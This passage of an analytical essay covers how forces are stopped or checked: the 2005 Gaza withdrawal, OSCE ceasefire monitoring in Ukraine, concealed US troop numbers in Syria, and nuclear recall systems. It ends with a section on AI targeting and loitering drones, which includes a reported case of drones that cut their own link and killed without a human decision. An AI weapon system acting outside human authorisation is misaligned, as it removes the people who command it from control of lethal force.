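Soldiers with homes or close relatives in the Gaza settlements could be excused from taking part. An officer might also quietly assign other troubled soldiers to the kitchen or a distant roadblock. This weakened discipline a little, since it rewarded soldiers who made their objections known. But it kept private conflicts from becoming public refusals that others might copy, and it spared the army trials that the opposition could have used to rally support.

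The government also used the timetable to press the settlers to leave on their own. Residents had until midnight on 16 August to go, and those who stayed longer risked losing part of their compensation. A large share had left by the deadline, so the soldiers had fewer families to remove. The speed of the operation also gave the refusal campaign little time to grow.

### Why the Israeli army obeyed

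The simplest explanation for the soldiers' obedience is that the order was plainly lawful. The cabinet and parliament had approved the withdrawal, and in June 2005 the Supreme Court upheld the law behind it by ten votes to one. Officers who disliked the plan had no doubt about who was entitled to command them. Lawful approval probably explains most of the obedience among secular soldiers and career officers. It explains less of the obedience among religious soldiers, because Shapira had told them that the order broke God's law rather than Israeli law, and a court could not settle that question.

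Yagil Levy, an Israeli sociologist, instead emphasizes the army's ties with the communities its soldiers came from. The religious community had for years sent its sons into combat units and the officer corps, where they had gained influence and respect. A mass refusal would have put that standing at risk, so the community's leaders had a reason to hold the campaign back, and the army had people it could bargain with.

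Events in July fit this view. Tens of thousands of protesters set out for Gaza and camped at the village of Kfar Maimon, where soldiers and police surrounded them. After three days, the settlers' leaders sent the crowd home rather than have it fight the troops, many of whom they regarded as their own sons. The leaders had always rejected the plan's legitimacy, so legal approval alone would not have led them to send the crowd home.

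Levy's explanation is hard to separate from good planning, however, because the ties that made religious leaders cautious also made the quiet arrangements possible. A company commander who knew his soldiers' families and rabbis could tell which soldiers were likely to refuse. If the army kept the most doubtful soldiers away from the houses, the low number of refusals is weak evidence of what those soldiers would have done there.

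A small operation two years later suggests that the choice of units accounted for a good part of the Gaza withdrawal's success. In August 2007 the army ordered an infantry battalion to help police remove two settler families from a market building in Hebron. About a dozen of its soldiers refused, roughly a fifth as many as in the whole Gaza withdrawal. As in 2005, the government had approved the order and the religious community had a stake in the army. The main difference was that the army sent an ordinary combat unit that included religious soldiers, with little of the preparation it had made for Gaza. The comparison is imperfect, because anger over Gaza may have made refusal more likely by then.

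## Checking that forces have withdrawn, in Ukraine and Syria

Foreign journalists watched General Gromov walk out of Afghanistan, and anyone could see when the last Israeli soldiers had left Gaza. A withdrawal is harder to check when troops stay in the area and only move their guns back, or when the order allows some troops to remain.

An army's own reports arrive quickly, but even honest ones can be wrong. In 1991 Washington was told that American troops held the junction at Safwan, then found that they did not. Outside observers have less reason to mislead, but they must arrive in time, and both armies must let them through. In October 1973 they arrived too late. Cameras, drones and satellites can cover places that observers can't reach, but a picture of a howitzer doesn't show who ordered it there.

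### The Minsk terms

Fighting began in the spring of 2014 between Ukrainian troops and Russian-led separatists in Donetsk and Luhansk, the two regions that make up the Donbas. An agreement signed in Minsk that September set a line of contact between them, but the agreement had collapsed by January. Negotiators signed a second one on 12 February 2015. The United Nations' *Package of measures for the implementation of the Minsk accords* (2015) gives the start of the ceasefire as 00:00 Kyiv time on 15 February. Both sides had to start moving their heavy weapons back by the second day and finish within 14 days, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Withdrawal of heavy arms to begin no later than second day*.

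The required withdrawal distance depended on the weapon. An English version of the agreement, *Package of measures for the Implementation of the Minsk agreements*, required a zone at least 50 km wide without artillery of 100 mm calibre or more. The zone was 70 km wide for most multiple rocket launchers, and 140 km for the longest-range ones (Tornado-S, Uragan and Smerch) and for Tochka missiles. Each side had to move back the same distance, so a howitzer had to be roughly 25 km from the line and a Smerch launcher roughly 70 km.

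The job of checking went to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that includes Russia and Ukraine. It had sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014, before the war began. But the February agreement did not oblige either side to declare how many heavy weapons it had. *A Peaceful Presence*, the OSCE's study of its first five years in Ukraine, says that only an addendum of September 2015 required this information, along with the locations of permanent storage sites. The addendum dealt with tanks, lighter guns and mortars, so a monitor who watched ten large howitzers drive away couldn't tell whether they were all the howitzers in the area or half of them.

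### Debaltseve

The separatists kept attacking Debaltseve, a road and railway junction, after the ceasefire began. Ukrainian troops there held a pocket with separatist forces on three sides. The line of September 2014 had left the town to Ukraine. The new agreement required Ukrainian troops to measure their withdrawal from the actual front and the separatists to measure theirs from the September line, but it did not mention Debaltseve. In Minsk, the leaders had disagreed over whether the Ukrainians there were already surrounded.

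Separatist leaders said that Debaltseve was inside their territory and that the ceasefire therefore didn't apply to it. They turned back OSCE monitors who tried to get there. The Ukrainian troops retreated from the town on 18 February 2015, three days after the ceasefire was due to start.

This was a weak reinterpretation, because the agreement made no exception for the town and the separatists' own reference line put it on the Ukrainian side. The separatists more likely attacked because they had almost captured a valuable junction, much as the Israelis had almost surrounded the Third Army in 1973. As with Lebanon in 2026, naming the place in the text might have prevented an agreement, since neither side was ready to give the town up.

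### How the monitors worked

By 2019 the mission had about 1,300 staff, including 766 monitors, according to Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020), in *Technological Innovation in the OSCE*. On a normal day it collected 50 or 60 patrol reports. Patrols drove along both sides of the line in daylight and flew small drones with a range of up to 5 km. Larger drones with infrared cameras could cover 160 km and fly at night. The monitors also used satellite images, examined craters to work out where shells had come from, and inspected storage sites to see whether the weapons were still there.

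At the end of 2020, the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine had 27 fixed cameras, but only four were in separatist-held areas. The OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) attributes this to the separatist authorities' refusal to help install more.

A "ceasefire violation" in the mission's tables is one observed instance of firing, such as a shot, a burst or an explosion. In Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE SMM observes almost 850,000 ceasefire breaches in Donbas* (2018), Alexander Hug, the mission's deputy head, equates about 846,000 violations with the same number of bullets and shells. The equivalence is only approximate, because a burst contains several bullets and the monitors missed a lot of firing. A mortar crew can add dozens of violations in a few minutes, while a sniper who kills someone adds one. The totals also include training fire away from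 the front, which accounted for about 5,000 violations in 2018.

Monitors often heard an explosion without seeing it. On 18 November 2021 they recorded 150 explosions in the Donetsk region, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE records over 660 ceasefire violations in eastern Ukraine on Nov 18* (2021). They identified 29 as outgoing fire, five as impacts and one as an airburst. For the other 115 they couldn't tell whether a gun had fired or a shell had landed.

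The yearly figures below come from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center for 2016 and 2017, and from the OSCE's *2018 Trends and observations* and *2019 Trends and observations*. The 2020 figures come from the Kyiv Post, Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021) and the OSCE's report on restrictions. The percentages are the shares in separatist-held areas, and nearly all the rest were in government-held areas.

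| Year | Ceasefire violations | Weapons in breach | Separatist-held share | Restrictions on monitors | Separatist-held share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 320,130 | 3,099 | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 401,336 | 4,065 | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 312,554 | 3,818 | 60% | 1,176 | 83% |
| 2019 | 299,633 | 3,661 | 75% | 1,013 | 90% |
| 2020 | 134,767 | over 1,800 | 87% | 848 | 95% |

The weapons column counts sightings, so one howitzer can be counted several times. The number of restrictions can fall even when monitors' access has not improved. In the second half of 2020 restrictions dropped from 655 to 193, partly because the mission sent out fewer patrols during the pandemic. The separatists had also completely closed the checkpoint where monitors had been refused most often, so monitors largely stopped trying to use it.

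Soldiers were shooting nearly as often in 2019 as in 2018, but with smaller weapons, which was an important improvement. The total number of violations fell by only 4 per cent, but explosions from tanks, mortars, artillery and rocket launchers fell from 8,470 to 3,373.

### What the monitors could not do

The mission's mandate was to establish and report facts, and the mission did not say who had broken the ceasefire. Readers could often work this out from the location and direction of fire. Giardullo and colleagues note that this restraint mattered less for withdrawn weapons, because a report that named the village where a tank stood also implied whose tank it was. Ukrainian journalists and campaigners wanted the mission to be more direct. But Russia could block any change to the mandate, and monitors who publicly blamed one army would probably have found it even harder to get through that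 army's checkpoints.

Mines endangered patrols even by day, and in April 2017 an explosion, probably from a mine, killed a paramedic on patrol. The mission thought night patrols too dangerous, yet 63 per cent of the violations it recorded in 2018 happened at night. Cameras and monitors at bases near the front picked up most of these, so the figures for places without either are probably too low.

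The OSCE's unarmed civilian monitors in Ukraine could not stop anyone from taking a gun out of storage. In the second half of 2020 they made only 32 inspections of storage sites and holding areas, down from 66 in the first half. At one site they found the gate locked and nobody there to open it. New weapons could also arrive from Russia. A separate OSCE mission watched two Russian border checkpoints. *The OSCE's Special Monitoring Mission to Ukraine* (Härtel, Pisarenko and Umland, 2021) says these covered about 40 km of the roughly 400 km of border outside Ukrainian control. In 2018 a long-range drone filmed trucks, one carrying an armoured vehicle, crossing the border on an unpaved road where there was no official crossing.

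Someone jammed the satellite navigation of these drones on 98 of their 141 flights in the second half of 2020. The mission couldn't tell which side was responsible, because the signal could have come from many kilometres away. It had a better idea of where people shot at its smaller drones, which happened nine times in government-held areas and eight times in separatist-held ones. Soldiers on both sides evidently objected to being filmed, although the separatists blocked roads far more often.

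### Whether monitoring reduced the violence

Härtel and colleagues conclude that the mission helped to calm the conflict between 2014 and 2019, and think its presence most probably prevented atrocities. They rely largely on press reports and the opinions of officials and analysts, so they can't establish what would have happened without monitors. They also report the opposite view, including that of a Ukrainian analyst who called the mission "absolutely powerless" to influence Russia.

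The case that monitoring helps is stronger for small local truces. The mission arranged pauses in the shooting so that technicians could repair water, gas and power lines, and sent patrols to both sides of the front during the work. The OSCE says its presence at these sites made fighting less likely. It has an interest in saying so, but the repairs did take place. Its public statements could cause trouble, though. In January 2017 Hug said he had seen Ukrainian troops setting up new positions near a water filtration station outside Donetsk. A Ukrainian news site suggested that his remarks had provoked a separatist attack there. The mission later helped get the station repaired.

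Across the whole front, commanders' decisions seem to have mattered more than monitoring. The two sides renewed the ceasefire five times in 2018, and each time violations fell sharply, by 77 per cent on average. After a week violations were back to half their old level, and after 15 days they had passed it. The monitors were there throughout, so their presence explains neither the drop nor the rise. Commanders on both sides could evidently get most of their soldiers to stop firing at short notice, but did not make them keep to the ceasefire.

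The longest lull began on 27 July 2020, when new ceasefire measures took effect. The average number of violations fell from 623 a day to 33, the Kyiv Post reported. The mission ran fewer patrols in eastern Ukraine in the second half of the year, 5,112 against 6,926 in the first. But it kept up the patrols that recorded violations, and a cut of a quarter in patrols could not account for a 95 per cent fall in violations. The head of the mission, Yaşar Halit Çevik, credited political will, according to OSCE's *Political will can yield concrete results on the ground* (2020).

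By February 2021 he was warning that the ceasefire was weakening because the political talks had made no real progress (OSCE, *Political progress needed to underpin security in eastern Ukraine*, 2021). In mid-September the monitors were recording about 267 violations a day, according to an OSCE status report (2021). Ukrinform reported that the daily average in December was about five times that of a year earlier. Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022 and then blocked the renewal of the mission's mandate.

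### The ceasefire of May 2026

Russia and Ukraine agreed to a US-mediated ceasefire from 9 to 11 May 2026. The OSCE's monitors had left four years earlier, and each army published its own figures. *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire* (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry accused Ukraine of 23,802 violations by the third day. Ukraine's general staff counted 180 clashes in 24 hours. A clash can include thousands of shots, so both numbers could be accurate, or both could be made up. The OSCE's tables had many faults, but its monitors counted the same things on both sides of the line.

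Both governments also said that their troops were only responding to attacks. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Russia had refrained from large-scale air and missile attacks but continued its assaults along parts of the front. The first part of his statement deserves more trust because it favoured the other side. If he was right, Russia stopped using the weapons that usually need an order from high command and let the ground fighting continue. An OSCE-style patrol could not have changed that decision, but it could have shown which side was advancing.

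### American troops in Syria

In December 2018 President Trump ordered American troops out of Syria, where they had been fighting the Islamic State group (ISIS) alongside Kurdish-led forces. His defence secretary, Jim Mattis, resigned, as did the envoy to the coalition against ISIS, Brett McGurk. Officials then persuaded Trump to leave about 200 soldiers in the north-east. He repeated the order in October 2019 and again agreed to leave a smaller force, officially 200 to 400 soldiers, to guard oil fields that the Kurds held.

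In November 2020, shortly before he retired, McGurk's successor, James Jeffrey, told Defense One that his team was "always playing shell games to not make clear to our leadership" how many US troops were in Syria (*Outgoing Syria Envoy Admits Hiding US Troop Numbers; Praises Trump's Mideast Record*, 2020). He said the real number in the north-east was "a lot more than" 200. Anonymous officials put it at about 900. Task & Purpose's *Top US official admits lying to Trump on American troop levels* cites a military official's figure of roughly 600 for July 2020, plus 150 at a base in the south.

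Jeffrey defended the policy, saying the troops had kept ISIS from recovering and had stopped Russia and the Syrian government from taking more ground. He thought a stalemate was about the best any administration could hope for in the region. Both times Trump wanted to leave, officials came up with "five better arguments" for staying, and he accepted them.

Trying to change a president's mind is a normal part of advising him, and Trump was free to reject the advice. But hiding the size of the force took away his chance to decide whether 900 soldiers were too many. Jeffrey may have been right about Syria, but the decision was still Trump's under Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong.

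Jeffrey later told a Vox reporter that nobody had violated any orders. He said Trump had never set an official number and had only talked of "a few hundred", so officials had tried to stay below 1,000. This is possible, but it fits badly with his earlier remark, since officials who thought they were complying had no need for shell games. General Raymond Thomas, a former head of US Special Operations Command, objected that an ambassador had no place in the chain of command and should not be hiding troop numbers. Since Jeffrey did not command the troops, either defence officials helped to blur the figures or he exaggerated his part. Jeffrey did not say who had given which number to whom, and "our leadership" need not mean Trump personally.

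The administration's own secrecy made the concealment easier. In 2017 it had stopped publishing troop numbers for Syria, and Trump had said he would not discuss them. Congress then passed a law requiring the Pentagon to publish the totals every quarter, but the Pentagon kept withholding them, according to Just Security. Journalists and members of Congress, who could have acted as Feaver's fire alarms, therefore had no official figure to compare with what Trump had announced.

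### An enemy's concealment and a subordinate's

Governments expect an enemy to hide weapons, so they ask for inspectors and drones before they sign an agreement. Hiding weapons also leaves traces. When separatists turned back a patrol, the OSCE recorded the place and date, and readers could guess that there was something behind the checkpoint. When an official gives the president a vague or outdated number, there is no such trace, and the president has no particular reason to doubt the number because he depends on the same officials for most of what he knows about the war.

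But a president who becomes suspicious has powers that the OSCE never had. The monitors knew for years that they were not seeing most of the border, and could only complain. Trump could have demanded a written count of every unit in Syria, sent an inspector to check it and dismissed anyone who had misled him. For that to work, he also needed to set a definite limit and say which troops it covered. Otherwise officials could have given him an accurate count and still argued that 900 soldiers were "a few hundred".

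## Building recall into nuclear forces

In most of the earlier cases, commanders had to work out how to stop a force that was already moving. The US Air Force planned in advance how to recall its nuclear bombers. In the late 1950s a Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed the bombers on the ground, so they had to take off at the first warning. But radar sometimes gave false warnings, so the air force needed a way to launch them without starting a war.

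### Positive control of bombers

Under positive control, a force attacks only if it receives a further valid order after setting out. The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* calls the procedure "Fail Safe". Before take-off, each crew learned the point on its route where it had to turn back unless it had received the "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* describes how, on a warning, the Strategic Air Command (SAC) sent a launch order to any or all of some 70 bases, and the crews took off towards their targets. Headquarters could use the flying time to find out whether the attack was real, and would very probably recall the crews before they reached the turning point. A crew that received the coded order to proceed still had to check it with its base and go through several other cross-checks.

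A bomber crew turned back unless it received a valid code to attack. It might hear nothing because its radio had failed or because Washington had not yet decided, and neither justified dropping a hydrogen bomb. A valid code was very unlikely to arrive by accident. The procedure also guarded against forged orders, because a crew that doubted its order went home. In 1815, by contrast, Captain Warrington doubted the news of peace and opened fire.

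In the air force's tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. In 1957 SAC had 11 per cent of its 1,528 bombers on alert, or about 168, according to Strategic Air Command (1991), the command's own history of its alert force. If all of them had taken off for a real war, about eight would have missed the order and turned back. If crews had instead been told to fly on unless recalled, a false alarm would have sent about eight bombers on to the Soviet Union. Even a recall with a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching each crew would have had a 15 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 168, assuming independent failures.

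Launching bombers this way on a false alarm could be dangerous, although the air force told the Joint Chiefs that it would not carry "the slightest risk". The Soviets could see bombers coming but could not know that they would turn round, and in April 1958 Moscow complained about such flights to the UN Security Council. Positive control also did not prevent crashes. SAC later kept some armed bombers in the air all the time, and two of them crashed, near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. At Palomares the conventional explosives in two bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. SAC stopped the flights soon after the second crash, partly because of their cost.

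The main weakness of having forces return when they receive no orders is that an enemy can send them all home by cutting communications. General Thomas Power, commander of the Strategic Air Command, joked that without communications all he commanded was his desk. Bruce Blair (2014), a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, writes that declassified studies found a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

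SAC tried to make sure that somebody could always send the order. From February 1961 to July 1990 it kept a general in the air day and night aboard a flying command post. From 1963 it also had rockets that could broadcast a recorded order to its forces from high altitude. The government also delegated authority to some commanders. Blair (1993) writes in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that senior officers could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Such arrangements lasted from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. Bomber crews would still have turned back if they received no order, but a general could have sent one without the president.

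### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Measures that reduce the risk of one failure tend to increase the risk of the other. Under positive control, eight bombers would turn back unless ordered to attack, so that none would start a war by mistake, even though they might miss a real one.

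Coded locks, known as permissive action links, also favour "never". A crew that has the weapon can't use it without a code held elsewhere. The United States began fitting them to weapons overseas in the 1960s, when it already had about 20,000 nuclear weapons. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) reports that the thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had none thirty years later. The navy relied on procedures instead.

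Locks protect against theft and rogue crews, but they can't stop an attack that the president has ordered and now regrets, because the crew already has the code. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the American system does not reset the codes or return the launch keys to their safes after a first strike. If a president wanted to fire one missile and then stop, the locks would protect less against a second launch than against the first.

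Blair wrote in 1993 that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed to order an all-out attack, despite a widespread belief that only the presidents had them. If Blair was right, the locks restrained crews and local commanders much more than the high command.

### Perimeter

Soviet planners also feared losing their leaders, but they worried more about failing to retaliate. In the 1970s they began designing Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, so that surviving missiles could be launched even if everyone in Moscow entitled to order a launch was dead.

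Blair pieced together how the system worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and American officials confirmed key details. In a crisis, the general staff would send a radio bunker a message containing part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. The bunker could then act without Moscow. If its instruments detected nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the general staff, the equipment would assemble a launch order and transmit it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order, and the missiles would fire without any action by their crews. In a test on 13 November 1984, one such rocket relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to the Kamchatka peninsula.

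Blair mentions a small team in the bunker to carry out mechanical procedures. Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that three officers were on duty when the system entered service in 1985. Two Soviet insiders gave the same American interviewer contradictory answers about whether anyone in the bunker had to decide to launch, in records published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said in December 1992 that light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the launch and that nobody would need to push a button. Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was not on and that Russia would activate it only in a crisis.

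Nine months later Viktor Surikov, whose team had designed the sensors, told Hines and colleagues that nobody had built the automatic trigger. The chief of the general staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Surikov had less reason to mislead, since he was admitting that his own design had been rejected, while Korobushin was arguing that an American strike on Soviet leaders would have been futile. The command rockets certainly existed, because American intelligence tracked the 1984 test. If Surikov was right, the officers in the bunker had to make the final decision, much like the American generals with delegated authority.

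In either version, once the general staff had activated Perimeter, the leaders had to stay in contact to prevent a launch, whereas an American bomber crew would not attack unless a message from its leaders got through. Perimeter also required signs of nuclear explosions before a launch. That condition protected against a launch caused by a broken cable, but less well against one during a limited nuclear war, when a few explosions could cut off leaders who were alive and trying to negotiate a ceasefire.

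Some people defend Perimeter as a restraint on launching nuclear weapons. An article on Gizmodo argues that guaranteed retaliation protected the Soviets from launching unnecessarily, because their leaders could wait. By Korobushin's account, radar confirmed an attack only about 14 minutes before the first impact, and the leadership might take more than 10 of those minutes to decide. Valery Yarynich, a former missile-forces colonel, made a similar case to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he is quoted as saying in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. This purpose would also explain why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret, even though secrecy made it useless for frightening the Americans.

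The argument works only if Soviet leaders trusted the system. Surikov said that those who really understood Soviet missiles and communications doubted they could survive an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first in a crisis. Perimeter would have done little to reassure a leader who shared those doubts.

Russia kept Perimeter after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thompson said in 2009 that it was still in place but on lower alert, according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Russian missile forces, said Russia had modernised it, according to *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* on the blog Russian Defense Policy.

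### Missiles after launch

A ballistic missile burns its fuel in the first few minutes and then coasts to its target, so it can't turn around. In 1958 the air force proposed launching only bombers if a warning was uncertain, because missiles "could not be turned back". The only way to stop a missile in flight is to disarm or destroy it.

Test missiles often carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missiles go off course. SAC refused to put these explosives on missiles armed for war. The journalist Eric Schlosser, quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, says SAC feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all its missiles in flight. Power worried that enemy agents might use such a device to "dud" the weapons.

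In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if either had an accidental or unauthorised launch, it would immediately make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Almost twenty years later, the physicist Sherman Frankel found no sign that the American government had even officially studied how to do this. He designed a system in which satellites or radar would detect a launch and a control centre would determine whether it was authorised. If it was not, the centre would send a coded signal by satellite to destroy the warhead during its flight through space. The centre would also have to tell the target country where to look, so that the country could see the warhead destroyed and would not retaliate.

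Frankel thought a conventional explosion might not convince the other side, because someone could fake one. He suggested instead setting off the warhead in space at very low yield, where satellites could confirm the explosion from its X-rays.

Frankel took the fear of sabotage seriously. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion combinations, so an enemy allowed 100 guesses would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. A spy could still steal the codes, so he proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the destruct device once leaders had irrevocably decided on war. This answers the objection if a president starts or expects the war, but it is less convincing after a surprise attack, when the people who would send the second code might be dead.

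Frankel also considered the objection that a president who could cancel a launch might play chicken with nuclear weapons, and replied that little in forty years of nuclear history suggested this. But he also argued that the device would make launching on warning a more credible threat, since leaders would have about 20 more minutes to find out whether an attack was real. The threat would be more credible because leaders would be more willing to launch. During those minutes, the other side would see missiles coming and have to decide whether to fire its own.

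A device to destroy missiles launched without authorisation therefore seems worth having if the codes can be kept safe, but one that leaders planned to use after ordering launches they had doubts about could make war more likely. The same hardware would serve both purposes, so governments would have to rely on rules to keep the two uses separate. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked the idea but preferred it to coded locks. A lock could stop a captain from firing, whereas a destruct signal would only destroy the missile after he had fired it. Cole (2001) reports in *Strategic Weapons* that Sam Nunn, a former US senator, proposed in 2001 that all countries with nuclear missiles install self-destruct devices.

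### The stand-down of September 1991

Weapons that haven't been launched are much easier to stop. On 27 September 1991, a month after hardliners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that all American strategic bombers would come off alert immediately. The 450 Minuteman II missiles would too. The United States was already due to retire them under START, the arms treaty he and Gorbachev had signed in July.

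A small group of officials had prepared the announcement in about three weeks. Susan Koch, a former American arms-control official, writes in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-1992* that Moscow and the closest American allies learned of it only hours beforehand. She notes that only the proposals for talks and for a formal agreement required Soviet reciprocity, so the bombers and missiles would come off alert however Gorbachev responded.

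The secretary of defense signed the order the next morning. At twelve bases, maintenance crews unloaded cruise missiles and bombs from about 40 B-52 and B-1 bombers. Missile crews removed codes and control panels from the launch centres so that nobody could transmit a launch order to the Minuteman IIs. Wing commanders reported each weapon to SAC headquarters in Nebraska as it came off alert. At 2:59 that afternoon, less than a day after the speech, General George Butler, SAC's last commander, heard that the crews had finished.

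Over the next two days, crews visited all 450 silos and fitted switches that prevented the missiles from launching. They finished on 30 September in Montana, at the silo where the first Minuteman had gone on alert during the Cuban crisis. The order to remove the panels and codes had taken effect quickly because it involved only a few launch centres. The work at the silos was slower but made the change harder to reverse.

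Gorbachev replied on 5 October that Soviet heavy bombers would not be on alert and that their weapons would go into storage. This probably changed little, since the Soviets had not normally kept the bombers loaded and ready to take off. He also took 503 long-range missiles off alert, 134 of them with multiple warheads. Both presidents promised deep cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range arms meant for use on or near a battlefield.

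### Why SAC complied so fast, and what lasted

Strategic Air Command was not under fire and had no ground to give up. It also knew how to take weapons off alert, having returned to normal after the alerts of 1962 and 1973 and practised raising its readiness in large exercises. The order named whole classes of weapon, so wing commanders did not have to interpret it, and they could see whether a bomber was still loaded.

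The generals also had little reason to resist. In late 1989 SAC's previous commander, John Chain, had proposed ending the continuous command-post flights, but civilian leaders at first refused because they thought it would send Moscow the wrong signal. Butler told his units that the stand-down was "an enormously exhilarating and gratifying moment". He probably meant it, since he later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, although the quotation comes from SAC's official history, where enthusiasm might be expected. In Feaver's terms, the president and the general wanted nearly the same thing.

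SAC still had 450 Minuteman III and 50 Peacekeeper missiles on alert, and could return its bombers to alert within 24 hours. Missile submarines continued their patrols. A general who had doubts about Moscow could therefore obey without feeling that he had left the country defenceless.

The promises were political and carried no legal force or inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research group that Nunn co-founded. NTI estimates that the two sides may have withdrawn 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest cut in nuclear arsenals so far, but says it is hard to establish how fully they complied. Satellites could photograph bombers on a runway, and START brought inspectors to missile bases, but nobody could count small warheads in Russian storage bunkers. American officials later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises about these warheads.

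The United States kept its bombers off daily alert for at least the next three decades, and the Minuteman IIs never went back on alert. Some other measures have been less durable. Bush had removed nuclear cruise missiles from ships and attack submarines, but in 2023 Congress ordered development of a new one for submarines.

Blair wanted to go further in 1993 by taking all nuclear forces off alert and storing warheads away from their missiles and aircraft. In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, the Obama administration considered lowering the alert rates of missiles but decided against it, according to NTI. Officials argued that in a crisis an enemy might attack before the missiles were back on alert. The objection is weaker for the bombers of 1991, because the United States still had missiles on alert and submarines at sea while it reloaded the bombers. It would be stronger if both sides took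 everything off alert, because each would have to watch for the other starting to reload.

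## What changes when AI operates the forces

A bomber crew under positive control turned back if it received no further order, because the air force had chosen that rule in advance. Designers of armed drones now have to decide in software what a drone does when it receives no further order. AI does not yet run an entire armed force, so the historical cases apply to that possibility only by analogy. They apply more directly to the drones and targeting software that armies already use.

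### What AI does in armed forces now

American forces use AI to help people choose targets. Their main tool is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as effectively the backbone of the plan to link the services' networks. The software may detect, identify or rank targets, but a person makes the final decision to attack, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026).

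Once an operator has marked a target on a screen, such as a vehicle, some drones can steer themselves into it even if the radio link drops. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and navigation aids are already routine there.

A fully autonomous weapon chooses its own target. A June 2026 report claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested ten such drones near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The drones reportedly cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without a human deciding to attack. The only source for the claim is the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Ukraine has not confirmed it and officially does not field such weapons.

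According to Small Wars Journal, this would be the first publicly reported case, but there is an earlier candidate. *Loitering munitions* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya, which appeared to find that pro-government forces had used the Kargu-2 drone to attack militias without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator controls every mission, though it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode. The evidence on Russia is no clearer, because CSIS states in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Strikes without human supervision may well have happened, but nobody has shown that they are routine.

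The United States plans to use many more drones. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

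Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon. CSIS wants the American definition to cover both drones and the software that assigns targets to many of them. A headquarters ordered to stop could use that software to halt every connected drone at once, but a fault in it could also keep them all going.

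### When the link fails

Many of these weapons are loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Most manufacturers say a person watches through a two-way data link and must authorise the attack. While the link works, the operator can call off an attack in seconds.

Designers can program the aircraft to respond to a lost link in one of four ways. One is to return to a set place, which is the closest equivalent to the bombers' rule. But the aircraft needs to know where it is, and an enemy who jams the data link may well be jamming satellite navigation too. Another is to loiter until the link comes back, which gives the operator more time to reach the aircraft, up to the limit of its fuel. The anti-personnel types that Bode and Watts examined can stay up for between 15 minutes and six hours.

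The drone can also continue its mission. A government that has just agreed to a ceasefire would like this option least, because the drone would keep attacking by default, much like a cut-off missile unit under Iran's mosaic defence. Finally, the drone can destroy itself. That reliably ends the attack, but an unexplained explosion over the front line an hour into a ceasefire could look like a breach.

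Many current drones have no useful response to losing their link. CSIS writes that most fall out of the sky or drift off course. Bode and Watts warn that public information about loitering munitions comes from a limited range of sources, often ones tied to the manufacturers. Outsiders therefore can't easily find out which weapons would stop.

Heavy jamming gives armies a strong reason to choose "continue", because a drone that goes home whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat. If the report from Chasiv Yar is true, those ten drones cut the link themselves, and no order to stop could have reached them afterward.

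### What the American directive requires

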